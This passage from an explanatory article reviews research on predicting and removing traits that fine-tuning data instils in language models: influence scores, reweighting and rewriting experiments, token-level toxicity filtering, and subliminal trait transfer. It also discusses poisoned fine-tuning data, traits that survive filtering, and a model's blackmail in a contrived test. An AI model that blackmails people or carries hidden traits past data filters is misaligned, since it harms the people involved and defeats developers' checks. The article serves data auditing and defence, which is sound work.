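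In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did forecast the size of behavioural changes, by adding the training data's average activations to those of the original model as it answered test questions. Their training data contained hidden signals and looked unrelated to the preferences it instilled in Qwen3-14B.

| How often the model names | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
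|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas as its favourite animal | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City as its favourite place | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda forecast was close, but the New York forecast had the wrong sign. The Reagan forecast amounts to a rise of 1 in log-odds, but the actual rise was 6.4. Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activations and reported results for the best one.

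A score based only on the data and the original model can't reliably predict how much a trait will change, because that also depends on the training procedure. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on the same 1,000 synthetic examples at three learning rates, the misaligned share was 2.1%, 7.1% and 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. The projection difference, one such score, would be identical in all of these runs.

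Retraining is still the better choice for one planned removal, but projections could help compare dozens. The developer could fine-tune on five or six varied versions of the dataset, using the intended learning rate and number of steps, then plot the log-odds of sycophancy against each version's average projection difference. If the points lie close to a line, the developer can use it to forecast roughly how many percentage points sycophancy would shift after similar changes to the same data.

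## When a predicted change in a trait fails to appear

Suppose the developer removes the 200 careless answers because their scores predict that doing so will reduce sycophancy, but the retrained model is as sycophantic as before. The scores may be wrong. They may also have identified the right examples, even if deleting them was the wrong remedy. Each score may have covered a whole answer when only a few words in it mattered. Or the trait may come from a pattern across the dataset that no single answer shows.

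### Deleting and doubling examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to change how often models abstain, or decline to answer questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as those based on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models of one to seven billion parameters on the same 64,000 ordinary instruction examples. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score every example by its estimated effect on the likelihood of suitable refusals to 300 held-out questions. They called the 1,600 highest-scoring examples (2.5% of the data) "helpful" and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples "harmful", referring only to the predicted effect on abstention.

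Next, they retrained each base model without one of the groups, or with that group's loss counted twice, and did the same with random groups for comparison. They kept the data order fixed and measured abstention at ten points during training. If the scores were right, deleting the harmful group or doubling the helpful one's loss would make the models abstain more, and the opposite changes would make them abstain less.

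Neither predicted change appeared reliably. The effects were unstable during training, rarely stood out from those of random groups, and sometimes went the wrong way. Trying other weights or changing the group size to 800 or 3,200 examples didn't produce a steady trend, and in several cases a larger group moved abstention in the wrong direction.

Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They used several attribution methods to rank 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their influence on a target behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Removing these documents did not work significantly better than removing random ones, and often worked worse. Filtering had succeeded in the Concept Influence experiments, but half of each dataset there consisted of bad examples of one narrow kind. In ordinary data,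 a trait probably comes from many examples that can substitute for one another.

### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and his co-authors then kept the questions in each group and replaced the answers with refusals. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random group rewritten | "Helpful" group rewritten | "Harmful" group rewritten |
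|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with attempted answers had the opposite effect, and rewriting more examples generally strengthened both effects. The extra abstentions weren't all correct. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with the helpful group and to 68% with the harmful group.

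These results support the choice of examples, because a refusal had more effect in the chosen groups than in random ones. On OLMo2-1B, most of the other selection methods the researchers tried performed much closer to random selection. Selecting examples by their projection onto a concept direction for unanswerability worked well for discouraging abstention but hardly at all for encouraging it, probably because many of those examples already contained refusals.

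Rewriting the answers in training examples doesn't test a forecast about removing or strengthening the existing answers. Suppose an example's existing answer lowers a trait score by 1, and a refusal in its place would raise the score by 5, both compared with leaving the example out. Deleting the example then raises the score by 1, while rewriting it as a refusal raises the score by 6. If the estimate for the existing answer is off by up to 2 in either direction, the forecast for deletion is between −1 and 3, so its sign is uncertain. The forecast for rewriting is between 4 and 8, which is still positive.

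Influence functions can also forecast the effect of rewriting training examples, as Koh and Liang showed. When Luo and colleagues rescored the rewritten examples on the original model, the scores rose for every group, and most for the harmful one. The actual changes went in the same direction, and the harmful group had the larger effect in three of the four models. But the researchers treat this comparison as a diagnostic, and it doesn't forecast how many percentage points abstention will rise.

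The sign of the original scores was much less informative. Refusals increased abstention in both groups, and the same example could fall into different groups for different models. Each other model's helpful group contained between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma's harmful group, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The size of a score may therefore be more reliable for identifying which examples matter than its sign is for predicting the direction of their effect.

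A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave weaker support for the selection. OLMo2-7B originally scored 0.79 for safety on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Rewriting the helpful group's answers to comply lowered the score to 0.33, and rewriting the harmful group's lowered it to 0.47, but rewriting a random group's lowered it to 0.35. The chosen groups had a larger effect than the random one on another benchmark, HarmBench.

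It is also unclear which part of the reweighting forecast failed. The influence scores estimated changes in the likelihood of particular refusals, but a language-model judge measured abstention. If retraining changed the likelihood as predicted but not the judge's results, the likelihood was a poor proxy for the trait. If the likelihood didn't change as predicted, the influence estimate was wrong, perhaps because the models were trained for only one pass through the data and hadn't converged. Measuring the same likelihood in the retrained models would show which happened.

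### Whole documents and single tokens

A document's influence score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so it can hide the few tokens that matter. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *IF-GUIDE* when they tried to make language models less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to rank the training documents by their average influence on a varied set of toxic completions.

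Removing 1% to 10% of the documents and retraining from scratch barely reduced toxicity. Removing 50% reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text worsened by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

Matlin and colleagues attribute this failure to a mismatch in granularity. Suppose, for example, that a document has 1,000 tokens, ten of them toxic with a true score of 10 each, and that every token's estimated score has an independent error of about 3. The toxic tokens add 100 to the document's total, but the errors typically sum to about $3\sqrt{1000}$, or 95, so the toxic contribution barely exceeds the noise. Each toxic token's true score, by contrast, is more than three times its typical error.

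Coalson and his co-authors changed the method in several ways:

1. Score each token separately.
2. Subtract the token's influence on harmless completions, because common words such as "the" can have high scores for almost any text.
3. Take tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with documents that contain many of them, and include the token on either side.
4. Stop after selecting 2% of all tokens, then train a new model with a penalty for making those tokens likely.

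The researchers sampled 25 completions for each prompt to measure toxicity. For Pythia-160M, the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 56.0% to 5.4%, while perplexity rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. A billion-parameter Llama model lost more fluency, with perplexity rising from 17.8 to 23.0.

The size of the unit was probably only part of the problem, because the scores and the treatment of the selected text changed too. The same study tested a simpler filter, which used a toxicity classifier to replace toxic training examples with clean text. This reduced toxicity by 39% or 46%, depending on the measure, which is more than removing half of the documents by influence did. The classifier had an advantage because the study also used it to measure the results. But the filter worked well on whole examples, so the influence ranking of documents was probably also poor.

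The penalty also trains the model against the selected tokens, whereas deletion only removes them. To isolate the effect of using a smaller unit, one would skip those tokens during training, without penalizing them, and compare the resulting model with one trained without the top-ranked documents.

### A trait that no example shows

Sometimes a trait passes from one model to another through data that looks unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and his co-authors reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical case, a "teacher" model that favours cats writes number sequences, and a "student" model fine-tuned on them starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

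Reading the examples one at a time is unlikely to reveal such a trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with the trait. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references to the trait had survived the filtering.

The theoretical account assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose a little training on the trait moves the teacher's parameters by $\delta_T$. On an unrelated prompt, its outputs change by approximately $J\delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$, its parameters move by

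$$\delta_S=\eta J^\top J\,\delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_T^\top\delta_S=\eta\lVert J\delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher changed by taking a small gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation, imitating the teacher can't raise that loss for the student. Cloud and co-authors proved a result of this kind.

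A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point and structure matter. The teacher and student both start with $a = b = 0$. The trait is $a$, and the answer to an unrelated question is $a+b$. The teacher acquires the trait by moving $a$ to 1, which changes its unrelated answer to 1. Training the student by gradient descent to copy this answer moves both of its parameters to 0.5, so it acquires half of the trait. If the student's unrelated answer were $b-a$ instead, the same training data would move $a$ to −0.5, pushing the trait in the opposite direction.

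The theory predicts the direction of the effect for small steps, but the effect can be tiny or zero. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned and tested. In one case the trait was a fondness for wolves, and Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning.

| Rank of the low-rank corrections | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
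|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, gave only the model's name and maker and called it a helpful assistant. The best rank differed between animals, and the effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning. That may be too broad, since small classifiers of handwritten digits can also acquire abilities this way without low-rank training. But a forecast for a language model has to account for the rank and the prompt.

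### Identifying a trait and forecasting it

Developers often fine-tune one model on answers written by another, which could unintentionally spread unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and other models lack, including blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples left these two traits in place, but replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed them. The abstention experiments showed the same pattern.

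Their results suggest that these two traits came largely from the teacher, but they couldn't identify which examples or features of the data let the traits survive filtering. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider. Another is that some examples show the trait too mildly for filters to catch.

In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported progress on finding such traits from gradients in *GhostBusters*. They used two sets of teacher answers, one with a planted trait and one without, and their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without a prior description of it. They note that simple methods such as a language-model judge can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that a subtle signal spread across a dataset is much harder to trace.

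*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* provides related evidence. Its experiments gave teacher models a trait by adding a vector to their activations, much as in the tests of persona vectors. The gradients of the resulting data correlated with that vector, which suggests that gradients could help audit data.

Forecasting a trait requires more than naming it. In *GhostBusters*, the researchers knew that one dataset carried a trait and had to name it. A developer with ordinary data doesn't know whether there is a trait to find, and would also need to know whether the fine-tuned model will show it and how strongly.

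Gradients could help forecast a change in a trait, but someone must first choose the trait and a way to measure it. GradDiff could suggest candidates, but the developer would still have to forecast each one and compare the forecasts with fine-tuned models. For now, GradDiff is better evidence that a hidden trait can be identified than that its strength can be predicted.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another, which complicates forecasts. In small models, adding clean examples sometimes strengthened an unwanted trait. A developer who tests only the suspicious part of a dataset could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole dataset is safe.

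### Checks before a large run

Small experiments could have revealed each of these problems before anyone paid for a large run.

| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting doesn't work | Delete and double the chosen examples, and do the same with random ones | Both changes move the trait the same way, or no further than random ones do |
| The unit is too large | Score the same documents for the trait and for ordinary text | The same documents come top in both rankings |
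| The trait is hidden | Fine-tune on the filtered data, and on another teacher's answers to the same prompts | The trait grows only with the original teacher |

To check reweighting for the 200 careless answers, the developer needs five versions of the data: the original, one with the chosen answers deleted, one with them doubled, one with random answers deleted, and one with random answers doubled. Training on each version with three seeds takes 15 runs. A smaller model may be good enough, since the examples that Luo and his co-authors chose with OLMo2-1B were generally still better targets for rewriting than random ones in the other three models. The developer should measure both the proxy and the judged trait in each run.

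The test set also has to be large enough to reveal a small change. If neither deleting nor doubling the selected answers has a clear effect, the developer could rewrite them before rejecting the selection.

The developer can check the unit without retraining by seeing whether most of an answer's score comes from a few words, such as a compliment to the customer, and whether those words also score highly for harmless answers. If only the compliments matter, it makes more sense to try editing them out than deleting the answers. The developer should also test a simple classifier that flags flattery, because it may do just as well.

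A trial for hidden traits should use the whole planned mixture, the intended starting model, the system prompt that customers' conversations will have, and the same kind of fine-tuning as the real run. A low-rank trial could give a false alarm about a full fine-tuning run, and a trial at one rank could miss a trait that appears at another.

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that even harmless fine-tuning tends to shift answers to open-ended questions. The second teacher's answers control for this drift. The same post warns against focusing only on the traits that transferred, so before the trial the developer should list the traits to measure, and afterward report the results for all of them.
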